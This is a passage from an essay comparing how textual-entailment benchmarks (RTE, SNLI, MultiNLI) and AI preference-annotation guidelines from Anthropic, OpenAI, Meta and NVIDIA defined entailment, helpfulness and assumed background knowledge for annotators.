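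The challenge measured results by accuracy, and the strict program was right on 409 pairs, one fewer than a program would have gotten by answering yes to everything. Yet among the question-answering pairs, nine of the strict program's ten yes answers were correct. Someone who wants only reliable answers might choose it over a much more accurate system, if they can accept getting no answer to most questions. Accuracy counts a missed answer and a false answer as equally bad, which is a judgment about users' needs and has little to do with the meaning of entailment.

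The low recall doesn't measure how many RTE pairs are strictly valid, because the program also missed inferences that PARC would have accepted, such as matching "the Boston team" with "the team from Boston". Vanderwende's analysis of the first challenge found that sentence structure alone was enough to decide 37 percent of the pairs, so much of the shortfall probably came from gaps in the program.

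Strictness didn't prevent answers that are wrong on any definition in this dispute, either. The program inferred from "The US sought the release of hostages" that hostages were released, because it had no entry marking "seek" as a verb whose object may never come about. It also inferred that girls and boys are segregated in high school from a text that described them as segregated there during sex education class.

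### From what readers would infer to what they are justified in inferring

The PARC researchers wanted to define the permitted kinds of inference, while Korman and colleagues tried to repair the definition that relies on a typical reader. They started from its 2009 version, which is almost identical to the 2006 one: T entails H if a typical human reading T would infer that H is most probably true. They then looked for pairs of T and H that this definition gets wrong.

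Suppose a text entails whatever a typical reader would infer on reading it. Then "Lions are dangerous" entails "I am reading something right now", because anyone reading the first sentence would infer the second, even though the second has nothing to do with lions. Korman and colleagues call this the problem of irrelevant trivialities. Requiring the reader to infer the hypothesis *from* the text solves it, since the reader's evidence for the hypothesis is the act of reading, not the claim about lions.

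That repair doesn't handle a similar case. Readers of the famously garbled line "All your base are belong to us" will infer that its author is not a native speaker of English. They do infer this from the text, but from its grammar, so the definition now has to refer to propositions, meaning what the sentences assert, instead of the strings of words.

The next pair shows that readers can overlook an entailment. If Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath, he does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. But most readers would not infer this, because they have never heard of ablutophobia. Korman and colleagues therefore replaced what readers *would infer* with what they *would be justified in inferring*. A reader is justified in an inference if it is reasonable given what they know, even if they never make it.

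The words "most probably" make the definition too broad, as a raffle example shows. John entered a raffle that had a million tickets. Readers are justified in inferring that he most probably lost, since his chance of losing was 999,999 in a million. But the text leaves open who won, so Korman and colleagues deny that it entails that John lost. Under their revised definition, which drops the reference to probability, T textually entails H if a typical human reading T would be justified in inferring the proposition H expresses from the proposition T expresses.

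Under the new definition, the axioms of arithmetic do not textually entail an obscure theorem that takes a hundred steps to prove. A reader who doesn't know the proof is not justified in inferring the theorem, even though a justification exists and each step may textually entail the next. The definition also covers inferences from false statements, because readers can infer a claim without believing it. From "The moon is made of green cheese" they may infer that the moon is made of cheese, though they know that both are false.

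The verdicts differ as follows. The column for the 2009 definition takes its wording literally, so the reader sees only T.

| T | H | Strict entailment | 2009 definition: would infer | Revised definition: justified in inferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are Algerians in Paris | There are Algerians in France | no | yes | yes |
| Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath | Charles does not have ablutophobia | no | no | yes |
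| John entered a million-ticket raffle | John lost the raffle | no | yes | no |
| The axioms of arithmetic | An obscure theorem with a very long proof | yes | no | no |

(The bath pair fails the strict test because a strong enough sedative might let someone with the phobia enjoy a bath.)

The bath example reveals a problem with the old definition's wording more than with how annotators applied it. RTE annotators always saw H as well as T, so they would have thought of ablutophobia as soon as they read the hypothesis. Korman and colleagues note in a footnote that the definition could refer to a human who reads both T and H. With that small change, the old definition handles the bath example without any appeal to justification.

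The appeal to justification matters where readers commonly make mistakes. Suppose T is "If the bridge is closed, the bus is late. The bus is late" and H is "The bridge is closed". If most readers would infer H, the pair is an entailment under the 2009 definition. It isn't under the revised definition, because the bus could be late for another reason. A large enough majority of annotators would settle the label under the 2009 definition, but under the revised one their votes are only evidence, and a careful annotator who disagrees with the majority can be right.

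The appeal to propositions fits poorly with implicature. Korman and colleagues accept that "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" textually entails that some passengers died, but the proposition that most survived is true even if everyone did. Readers infer the deaths because the author wrote "most" when "all" was available. This inference depends on the author's wording, as does inferring from bad grammar that the author is not a native speaker. A definition that allows the first inference and excludes the second needs a further distinction. The PARC idea of commitment could supply it, because an author who writes "most" is answerable for suggesting "not all", while an author who makes a grammatical mistake has not committed to being a non-native speaker.

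The raffle example is harder to reconcile with the pairs that Korman and colleagues accept. They agree with the RTE organisers that the Yemen pair is an entailment, yet nobody could put the probability that an Arab state's national language is Arabic as high as 999,999 in a million. If readers may infer Yemen's language outright but not John's loss, high probability is not what justifies an inference.

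One way to separate the two cases is to ask how a reader would react if H proved false. If Yemen's national language were not Arabic, the reader would expect an explanation. If John won the raffle, the reader would not need one, since somebody had to win. Korman and colleagues come close to this idea when they point out that someone wins the raffle and that there is no good reason to think it isn't John. The test also matches some official RTE labels. A postponement of Orhan Pamuk's trial would have surprised nobody, but readers would be surprised if the cardinal shot at Guadalajara airport had lived into the following year. Annotators may find it easier to say what would surprise them than to estimate a percentage. But they would still disagree about the green cards, because only some would be surprised to learn that green cards are easy to get.

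Anyone who writes a helpfulness guideline faces a similar choice between asking annotators which answer users would prefer and asking which answer users would have good reason to prefer. Suppose one of two answers is fluent and confident but contains an error most users would miss. An annotator who spots the error should still mark that answer as better if asked to predict users' preferences, but as worse if asked what users have good reason to prefer. Over many such pairs, the choice of instruction would determine whether the reward model gives high scores to persuasive mistakes. The comparison doesn't extend to matters of taste, because preferring short answers isn't a mistake in the way that inferring "Tom is from Italy" from "Tom is from Paris" is.

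### Captions, and "what you know about the world"

By 2015 researchers needed more data, because each RTE data set had fewer than a thousand training examples. That was too few for neural networks, which have since replaced hand-built pipelines like PARC's. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus, with 570,152 pairs. Manning was one of the paper's four authors. The title uses "inference" where the 2005 organisers used "entailment", but "entailment" remained one of the three labels, along with "contradiction" and "neutral".

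Before they could collect labels, Bowman and colleagues had to address how to tell whether two sentences describe the same event, which neither the PARC categories nor the typical-reader standard had settled. For example, one sentence might report a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. An annotator can defend either label, and reading more carefully won't settle which to choose.

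A blanket rule on whether to assume that two sentences describe the same event fails either way. If annotators never assume it, almost no sentences contradict each other, except sweeping statements about everything or nothing. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both an appointment and a lunch. Entailment has a similar problem, since "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" is New York.

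Their remedy was to tie each pair to a photograph. They took captions from an existing collection to serve as texts, and hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write the hypotheses. The workers saw a caption but not the photo. The instructions told them to use "only the caption and what you know about the world" and to write three new captions:

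- For entailment: "Write one alternate caption that is definitely a true description of the photo."
- For neutral, a caption that "might be a true description" of it.
- For contradiction, a caption that is "definitely a false description" of it.

The sample answers for a caption about two dogs running through a field were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. The instructions explain that the last is false because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. This reasoning holds only if both captions describe the same dogs at the same moment, as they must if they describe the same photograph.

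The photograph also changes what "contradiction" means. One SNLI text is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". Both could be true on the same afternoon, but all five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction because the two sentences could hardly describe one picture. Bowman and colleagues say that their method greatly reduces, but does not completely solve, the problem of deciding whether two sentences refer to the same events and people. Given a caption about a dog in the grass, workers still have to assume that it is the only dog that matters.

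SNLI has features that each side of the 2005 dispute wanted. Its hypotheses are invented sentences, as PARC had wanted, and untrained people wrote and labeled them using their own judgment, as Manning had wanted. But because the workers wrote whatever came to mind rather than examples of particular kinds of inference, the entailment label covers implicatures and common sense as well as strict entailments. This freedom also produced regularities in the workers' wording that models later learned to exploit.

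"Definitely true" sounds stricter than the RTE organisers' "most likely true", but how strict it was in practice depends on the rest of the sentence, which let workers draw on anything they knew about the world. Workers also didn't have to decide borderline cases when they wrote the pairs, because they could choose captions that were safely true. The instructions could therefore work for most pairs without specifying exactly what counted as "definitely" true.

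*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to ten kinds of writing and speech, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Its corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. There were no photos to refer to, so the non-fiction prompt introduced each line as a description of "a situation or event". Workers had to write one sentence that was "definitely correct about the situation or event in the line", one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. They could again use what they knew about the world.

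A "situation" identifies what two sentences are about less precisely than a photograph does. In one MultiNLI example, the text is "Met my first girlfriend that way", from a conversation, and the hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". The official label is contradiction, although one annotator chose neutral. Whether the sentences conflict depends on what "later" is later than, and neither sentence makes that clear.

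Williams and colleagues described the task more strictly to other researchers than to the workers. They told researchers that an entailed hypothesis is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true", but the workers' prompt contains neither "necessarily" nor "whenever". A worker who reads that there are Algerians in Paris can write that there are Algerians in France and be sure that this is definitely correct. The same sentence is doubtful under the description given to researchers, because the text does not strictly entail it.

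## What have developers told annotators that "helpful" means?

Manning wanted untrained people to label entailment by their own judgment, and Anthropic later took much the same approach to helpfulness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training method rather than define "helpful", so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the word "as they see fit". They also argued that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules. Other developers have since written much longer guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish documents on how their assistants should behave.

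### Anthropic's appeal to intuition

The workers chatted with a model about any task they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the "more helpful and honest" one, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic chose its regular workers mainly for how well they wrote, without first checking whether their choices matched the researchers'. Skipping that check made sense if the workers' intuitions were the standard, because there was then nothing to check them against.

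Still, Anthropic put some limits on the word "helpful". It told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were also honest, although it didn't expect them to check many facts. This instruction departed a little from ordinary usage, in which a comforting lie can be helpful.

A linked page of expanded instructions told workers to ask themselves whether a reply was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help them, either directly or by getting information that would make it easier to help later. In one example, a cat owner who has just got a dog asks how to introduce the two. A reply that calls the pets cute and asks for a fuller description is friendly but indirect, because the assistant doesn't need the description. In another, someone asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. Answering $317 is a "terrible response", because the assistant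 can't know the price. Admitting that it can't search the internet is good, and adding a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars is better.

With these examples, Anthropic asked workers to discount some things they might otherwise like, such as a precise price. In the terms of the entailment dispute, it started from people's actual preferences and moved some way towards those they would be justified in having.

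Bai and colleagues tested the reward model on a separate set of pairs, and it picked the better reply 86 percent of the time. It was confidently wrong on three pairs, each time scoring a thorough but misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests Google. The worse reply is a fluent explanation that gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win out of 538.

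Many people would rather have a partly accurate explanation than none, so the model's choice is an error only if honesty matters more than usefulness. The expanded instructions warned workers not to reward false statements, but workers had to notice them first. Bai and colleagues suspected another cause, since researchers had written the misleading reply and the reward model had learned only from replies that models wrote.

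### OpenAI's two orders of priority

OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors more detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues rewrote these during the project, both when they were confusing or inconsistent and as the team "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure". Early and late comparisons may therefore reflect somewhat different guidelines.

The team also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use it. The team replaced this with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. The PARC researchers had similarly preferred named kinds of inference to one broad judgment of entailment. Narrow questions are easier to answer consistently, but they miss any harm that nobody thought to list.

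The paper prints excerpts from the instructions for the final evaluation, but not from those for the training labels. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, which includes "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". It shouldn't assume that "the president" means the US president. It also shouldn't invent context unless the task implies it, which contractors still had to judge. If a user wants a polite reply to an email, the assistant shouldn't add that the user is busy now but free next weekend. If the user wants an email to Socrates, it can make up whatever it needs.

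Contractors labeling the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they were told to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "this is what we really care about". They could still prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and did not concern something high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application.

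The same pair of answers could therefore get opposite labels. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a former landlord, and one answer supplies a convincing threat while the other politely refuses. A contractor following the training priorities should prefer the threat, while one following the evaluation priorities should prefer the refusal. The reward model learned only from labels made under the training priorities, so OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT by a different standard from the one it was trained to meet.

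Ouyang and colleagues deliberately put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness in training. Putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and it might then have refused innocent ones too. How much a model should refuse also depends on where customers use it. The researchers left these decisions to later work, so the training order was a temporary choice rather than a theory of what "helpful" means.

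After about a page of definitions and exceptions, the instructions left borderline cases to the contractors' natural judgment. Contractors were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

### Separate labels for safety

Meta spared its annotators this ranking problem by having them judge helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of openly released models. Helpfulness meant how well an answer fulfilled the user's request and provided the requested information. By that definition, detailed instructions for making a bomb "could be considered helpful", and only the safety guideline excluded them.

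Anthropic had also collected the two kinds of preference separately, but then trained a single reward model on a mixture. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Meta trained two reward models and combined their scores by a rule. Before some rescaling, the reward for an answer was

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15;
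- the helpfulness score, in all other cases.

On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold flagged 55 percent of unsafe answers, and 89 percent of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Meta's engineers settled the trade-off between helpfulness and safety once, in a rule that anyone can read, while OpenAI's evaluators had to settle it for each pair.

Meta also recorded how strongly annotators preferred an answer, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". It passed this information to the reward model by subtracting a margin, m, from the gap between the scores:

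loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m))) )

If the margin m is 1, a chosen answer that scores one point higher than the rejected one has a loss of 0.69, instead of 0.31 without the margin, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta used larger margins for stronger preferences. Anthropic also recorded how strong each preference was, but used this only to drop the weakest ones.

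One of Meta's decisions about the safety data is hard to classify as either natural judgment or justified preference. The team left out every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer the safer one. This is an odd claim about what people do prefer, because the discarded labels were evidence against it, though some may have been mistakes. The exclusion makes more sense as a decision about which preferences Meta wanted its model to learn.

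### Scales and tie-breaking rules

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the chipmaker NVIDIA had about 1,000 annotators rate answers from 0 to 4 on five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An answer earned the top helpfulness rating if it was "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for".

"Spirit" leaves much to the annotator's judgment, but the examples narrow it. In one, following the spirit of the request includes answering in the form the user asked for. The user supplies a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3, though it is just as correct.

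The HelpSteer2 reward model learned to predict all five ratings, not which of two answers an annotator would choose. The ratings captured some of the reasons that an ordinary preference pair leaves out. If annotators liked a long answer because it was accurate, the separate ratings for correctness and verbosity showed that. Helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.06 with verbosity. So on these prompts the helpfulness rating added little to the correctness rating, which also covered whether the answer did everything the user had asked. Wang and colleagues think this happened because nearly all the answers were coherent by then, so correctness was what distinguished good answers from bad ones.

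In 2025 NVIDIA returned to comparisons and gave annotators rules for turning ratings into a preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had them compare overall helpfulness first, then correctness, coherence, length and complexity of language. Within correctness, following the user's instructions came before factual accuracy. Annotators also had to weigh mistakes instead of counting them. If a user asks who won football's Euro 2024, which Spain won in Berlin on 14 July, an answer that names Spain but gets the city and date wrong is better than one that names England and gets both right, because the user asked about the winner.

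Some of the rules are numerical. If a user writes in Chinese, a reply in English loses two points for clarity and a reply in Japanese loses four. The penalty for English is smaller because annotators could assume that the user knew English.

This is closer to the PARC approach than any of the earlier guidelines, but the first criterion on the list is "overall helpfulness", the notion the list should make precise. That rating covers the other scales and "any other relevant quality consideration". An annotator who strongly prefers one answer for an unlisted reason can therefore count that reason under the first criterion, which outranks all the others.

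The rules for ties can also conflict. Annotators may base their preference on length when two answers tie on every criterion ranked above length, but another instruction says they should slightly prefer the shorter answer. An annotator who likes long answers can therefore follow the first instruction and break the second.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA project, offers some evidence on whether annotators follow such guidance. Its annotators were told to focus on the "substance" of answers, and they wrote a short justification for every choice. A language model sorted the justifications. About 90 percent mentioned qualities close to the five scales, 6 percent mentioned style, and just over 1 percent mentioned sycophantic qualities, such as echoing the user. The researchers took this as a sign that the guidance had worked. But annotators who know they should judge substance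 have a reason to write about substance, even if neat formatting swayed them.

| Preference data | Who wrote the requests | What annotators recorded | What the reward model learned to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | the annotators | the better of two replies | the annotators' choices |
| Ouyang and colleagues | mostly OpenAI's customers | a ranking of four to nine answers | the choice between any two answers |
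| *Llama 2* | the annotators | the better of two answers and by how much | the choices, with one model each for helpfulness and safety |
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer2) | mostly ChatGPT users | five ratings for each answer | the ratings |
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3) | ChatGPT users | five ratings, the better answer, by how much and why | the choices |

NVIDIA also used the HelpSteer3 data to train a reward model that writes out its judgment. Unlike a standard reward model, this one received the guidelines in its prompt. Training rewarded it for ratings and rankings close to the annotators'.

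Anthropic's and Meta's annotators judged answers to their own requests, so they knew what they had meant, although people paid to write requests may not have had the needs they described. OpenAI's and NVIDIA's annotators had to work out what a stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a contractor's reading of a prompt might differ from what the user had intended. RTE annotators also read other people's sentences, but their definition of entailment concerned what a typical reader would infer, so the correct answer didn't depend on what the writer had privately intended.

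### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

In 2024 OpenAI published the Model Spec, a general description of how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* presented it as guidelines for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI also planned to explore how far a model could learn directly from the Model Spec.

The document's role has since widened. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for both training and evaluation, written mainly for people rather than models. OpenAI deliberately leaves out the training recipe because it may change while the desired behavior stays the same. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec.

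Much of the Spec concerns whose instructions the assistant should follow when they conflict. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, which mainly forbid serious harms. Other rules are defaults. The assistant may adjust its tone to suit the context, but should depart from truthfulness only when explicitly instructed to.

Pairs of example answers show how to apply the rules. When a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, an answer that supplies the plan complies, while one that first raises the ethics of selling tobacco breaks the rule. The example is in effect a preference pair with the reason attached. An annotator who dislikes the tobacco industry might well prefer the second answer, and might have good reasons to, but the label would stay the same. Korman and colleagues distinguished what readers would infer from what they would be justified in inferring.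 An annotator applying the Spec must instead judge which answer OpenAI wants its assistant to give.

OpenAI argues that a short goal such as "be helpful and safe" isn't enough to guide even a very capable model, because its meaning depends on context and values, and intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. It adds that so short a rule would give people nothing specific to argue about and would in practice leave every decision to the model. The PARC researchers had similarly wanted the RTE organisers to state their grounds for allowing an inference. OpenAI's standard for a good rule resembles a test of agreement between annotators. One reader of the rule should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking it, except in borderline cases.

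The rules keep changing, sometimes on points that earlier guidelines had already covered. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the assistant should correct the premise. NVIDIA told its annotators to generally prefer answers that addressed a false premise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update to the Spec that again clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises.

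The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment than on rules. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the user's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate wish. It should encourage people to rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection. Of all these documents, the constitution comes closest to a standard based on which answer users would be justified in preferring. Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution and has Claude use it to produce more training data, including rankings of possible answers. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly worked from their own sense of "helpful".

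### What a developer may stipulate

People who disagree about the Peugeot pair can still agree that its text doesn't strictly entail its hypothesis, because the possible-worlds definition settles that question. The typical-reader definition can then be called looser or stricter by comparison. Helpfulness has no strict definition to compare others against. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to combine human and AI annotators, reports that some preferences remained "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even under structured rules.

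Some parts of helpfulness have right answers, such as who won Euro 2024 or whether a reply to a yes-or-no question was "yes" or "no", but there is no right answer to how much each part should count. Suppose a user asks for ten facts about Portugal, and one answer gives ten, one of them false, while another gives nine true ones. An annotator who finds the two equally helpful overall should prefer the first under the HelpSteer3 order, which puts following instructions before accuracy. Under OpenAI's final evaluation of InstructGPT, an annotator would probably prefer the second. Neither annotator has made a mistake, and there is no stricter notion of helpfulness that could show which ranking is correct.

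A developer can settle such a case by choosing an answer, which the RTE organisers could not do. The organisers could set rules for their task, such as ignoring tense, but they couldn't decide what English sentences mean. When the PARC researchers objected that a conflict between hippos and people need not involve an attack, the organisers couldn't have answered that "conflict" meant "attack" in their data, because a program trained on that meaning would have misread English. Critics may call OpenAI's tobacco rule a bad one, but it can't be a misreading, because a company can decide how its own product should behave.

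The lack of a formal core is therefore less of an obstacle than it appears, at least for a developer willing to make decisions and write them down. But a developer can only stipulate what the assistant should do, not whether doing it helps. It can't decree that advice about a cat and a dog will work, or that users will be glad of it. OpenAI accepts something like this when it revises the Spec in response to public feedback.

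Developers have also defined "helpful" in different ways. Bomb-making instructions could count as helpful under Meta's definition. In HelpSteer3, a refusal could be helpful if it gave useful context and reasons, and Anthropic's expanded 2022 instructions required a polite refusal of highly inappropriate requests. Developers also borrow from one another. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI has placed the Spec in the public domain so that others can adapt it. Developers share labels too, but a label doesn't include the definition behind it.

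Meta mixed preference data from Anthropic, OpenAI and others into its own training sets, and its experiments showed no sign that this made its reward models worse. Perhaps the definitions of "helpful" agree on most pairs, as strict and ordinary definitions of entailment do, and differ on relatively few contested ones. Those differences would barely change average accuracy, even if the contested pairs were the cases the guidelines were written to settle.

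## How much should a reader or an annotator be assumed to know?

Two annotators can agree on how strictly to read a text and still label a pair differently if one of them knows a fact the other doesn't. In their definition, the RTE organisers assumed a typical reader with ordinary background knowledge, but they never listed what that reader knew. Zaenen and colleagues pointed to two pairs from the first challenge whose labels seem to rest on different assumptions about what the reader knows.

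In one pair, the text reports the death of a farmer who had been in contact with cows that had "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease". The hypothesis that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease is labeled True. In the other, the text quotes Kurt Cobain, the leader of the band Nirvana, and mentions his "Teen Spirit" coda. The hypothesis that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana is labeled False.

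Both inferences depend on recognising a shortened name. The PARC researchers searched the web for "BSE" and found that it could also mean the Bombay Stock Exchange, breast self-examination or Brain Surface Extractor, so a reader has to know that the long name belongs to a disease. They asked why an annotator could be assumed to know this but not to know that people often call the Nirvana song "Teen Spirit".

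The BSE hypothesis gives the reader some help, since its initials match and "bovine" means "of cattle". The Yemen pair, also labeled True, offers no such help, and its text never mentions a language. To infer that Yemen's national language is Arabic, a reader has to know that people in Arab states usually speak Arabic and, as Korman and colleagues note, that countries typically have a national language. Neither fact is obscure, but the title of Nirvana's best-known song isn't obscure either.

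The line between common and specialist knowledge is also hard to draw. In another pair labeled True, female employees are suing Wal-Mart, claiming it kept them out of management because they were women. The hypothesis is that Wal-Mart is being sued for sexual discrimination. Zaenen and colleagues thought this inference took specialized legal knowledge, such as how discrimination differs from harassment, but many newspaper readers would make it without noticing that they had used any legal knowledge.

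### When knowledge alone proves the hypothesis

Anyone who knows that Yemenis speak Arabic could mark that hypothesis True without reading the text. A program with a large enough encyclopedia could do the same, and its score would reflect how many facts it had stored instead of how well it drew inferences. To prevent this, NIST's *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines* of 2009 required the text and the reader's knowledge to entail the hypothesis together. The TAC guidelines of 2011 give the rule in full, including the condition that the reader's knowledge alone must not entail the hypothesis.

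NIST's *RTE 5 Main Task Guidelines* apply the same idea to a text about the space capsule that carried the astronaut Gus Grissom in 1961. The text says the capsule was recovered on the 30th anniversary of the first moon landing, and the hypothesis is that people first touched the moon in 1969. Most readers know this is true, but the guidelines label the pair "unknown" because the text doesn't give the year of the recovery, so readers can't count back thirty years from it.

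The rule can separate two hypotheses that a reader would be equally willing to believe. One text in the 2011 guidelines reads "Rising air and ocean temperatures have been cited", and the sentence before it makes clear that they are cited as a cause of shrinking Arctic ice. The text entails "High temperatures shrink the Arctic ice", because it adds the information about temperatures, but not "The ice is melting in the Arctic", which the reader already learned from the previous sentence. A "no" here means only that this sentence isn't the reason for believing the hypothesis, even if the reader does believe it. This distinction makes sense for a summariser, which has to find the sentences that carry a given piece of information.

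Under this rule the Yemen pair is still an entailment, but to reach that verdict annotators have to imagine a reader who knows slightly less than they do. They must set aside what they know about Yemen and ask whether "Arab state", together with their general knowledge of Arab states, would have been enough.

Annotators also have to decide which background knowledge they may use, and logic can't decide that for them. Anyone who knows that the moon landing was in 1969 also knows that either the text about Grissom's capsule is false or the landing was in 1969. That either/or statement entails the hypothesis only when combined with the text. By the letter of the rule, the moon pair would then be an entailment, and so would any other pair whose hypothesis the reader already knows to be true. No annotator would reason like this, but only because people have a sense of what counts as general knowledge,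 which the rule assumes.

The background knowledge assumed in an entailment label is sometimes wrong. TAC accepted a text about the receding edge of the Exit Glacier, in Alaska's Kenai Fjords National Park, as entailing that ice is melting in the Arctic, and listed "Alaska is in the Arctic" as the background knowledge required. But the glacier is in southern Alaska, more than 400 miles south of the Arctic Circle. An annotator who knew this would have disagreed with the official label. A definition based on typical readers supports that label only if typical readers make the same mistake.

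### What kinds of knowledge the pairs required

In *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3*, Clark, Murray and colleagues (2007) examined 100 of the pairs labeled as entailments in the third challenge. Very few depended only on grammar and simple relations between words, such as synonymy. The vast majority required significant world knowledge, and the largest category was small facts about how things usually happen, such as that a bear has to attack people before it can kill them.

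Readers use such facts without noticing. "The O. J. Simpson murder trial" supports the hypothesis that Simpson was accused of murder, but the same phrase could describe a trial for the murder of O. J. Simpson. Clark and colleagues point out that only a mention of "Simpson's attorneys" elsewhere in the sentence suggests that he was still alive, and so was the accused.

Not everything on their list is knowledge. For example, the step from "shot dead" to "murder" fails if the shooter acted in self-defence. In *Towards a Taxonomy of Textual Entailments*, Przepiórkowski, Kozakoszczak and colleagues tried to write out every step from text to hypothesis for pairs in the same challenge, using a Polish translation. They had a category for steps that hold unless the context cancels them, as implicatures do, but some steps were too weak even for that, and they tagged these "wishful thinking fallacies".

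LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, made a more detailed count. They started with 600 pairs from RTE-5 and set aside those labeled unknown and those a reader could settle mostly from the language. One of them then spent more than three months sketching proofs of the labels for the remaining 108 pairs. For example, one text says that a woman who had given birth to octuplets also had six other children, and the hypothesis is that she has 14 children. The proof requires the definition of "octuplets" and the sum 8 + 6.

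The proofs used 221 statements about the world. LoBue and Yates devised 20 categories, which covered all but six of the statements, and asked five undergraduates to sort them. The students' overall kappa was 0.68. Some of the categories were:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Share of statements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia | 16.5% | 0.93 |
| Relations with only one possible value | a person has only one father | 8.7% | 0.66 |
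| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people | 6.1% | 0.97 |
| Knowledge shared by a culture | a half-hour drive is "near" | 2.1% | 0.27 |
| Well-known public figures and bodies | Berlusconi is prime minister of Italy | 1.4% | 0.43 |

The kappa values measure whether the students agreed on a statement's category, not whether they would have known it. The shares are more informative, and they show that facts about famous people and organisations, the kind at issue in the Nirvana pair, were rare. An encyclopedia could supply those facts, but it would help less with the rule that one person can't have two fathers, which nobody thinks to write down. Background knowledge can also go out of date, as the Berlusconi example has since NIST ran the challenge.

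About 3 percent of the statements were really assumptions about the text, a category LoBue and Yates called "omniscience". In one text, a man named Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the hypothesis is that he is accused of robbery. The official label is contradiction. To justify it, LoBue and Yates had to assume that the text mentioned every charge against him.

### Entailment for chemists and New Zealanders

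Korman and colleagues proposed defining entailment relative to a group, which avoids choosing one reader for all purposes. On their definition, T textually entails H for group G if a typical member of G who reads T would be justified in inferring H from it. In their first example, the text is "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" and the hypothesis is "FeSO4·7H2O is green". The name and the formula refer to the same compound, so a chemist can make the inference at once, but most people have no grounds for it.

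In the second example, the text says that Phil Rudd is from Tauranga and the hypothesis is that he is from New Zealand. New Zealanders know Tauranga as one of their larger cities, so the *New Zealand Herald*'s search page should return the text to a reader who asks whether Rudd is a New Zealander. The same text would not answer the question for a foreigner who doesn't know where Tauranga is.

Korman and colleagues think software could handle this by varying the background facts it uses. One theorem prover, for instance, took its geography from the CIA's Factbook. Giving a program every available fact would be a mistake, since it would return answers that only an equally well-informed reader could use.

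On this view, the BSE and "Teen Spirit" labels could each be right for a different group. But the first challenge had only one group, people in general, and it is hard to describe a typical person who knows what BSE stands for and has never heard of the song.

The proposal also distinguishes the annotator from the reader. Annotators who don't know chemistry would find no entailment in the ferrous sulfate pair, although the entailment holds for chemists. These annotators could look up the compound, just as an annotator anywhere can find out in seconds that Tauranga is in New Zealand, but it is harder to find out whether the intended reader also knows the fact.

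### Two questions for a helpfulness guideline

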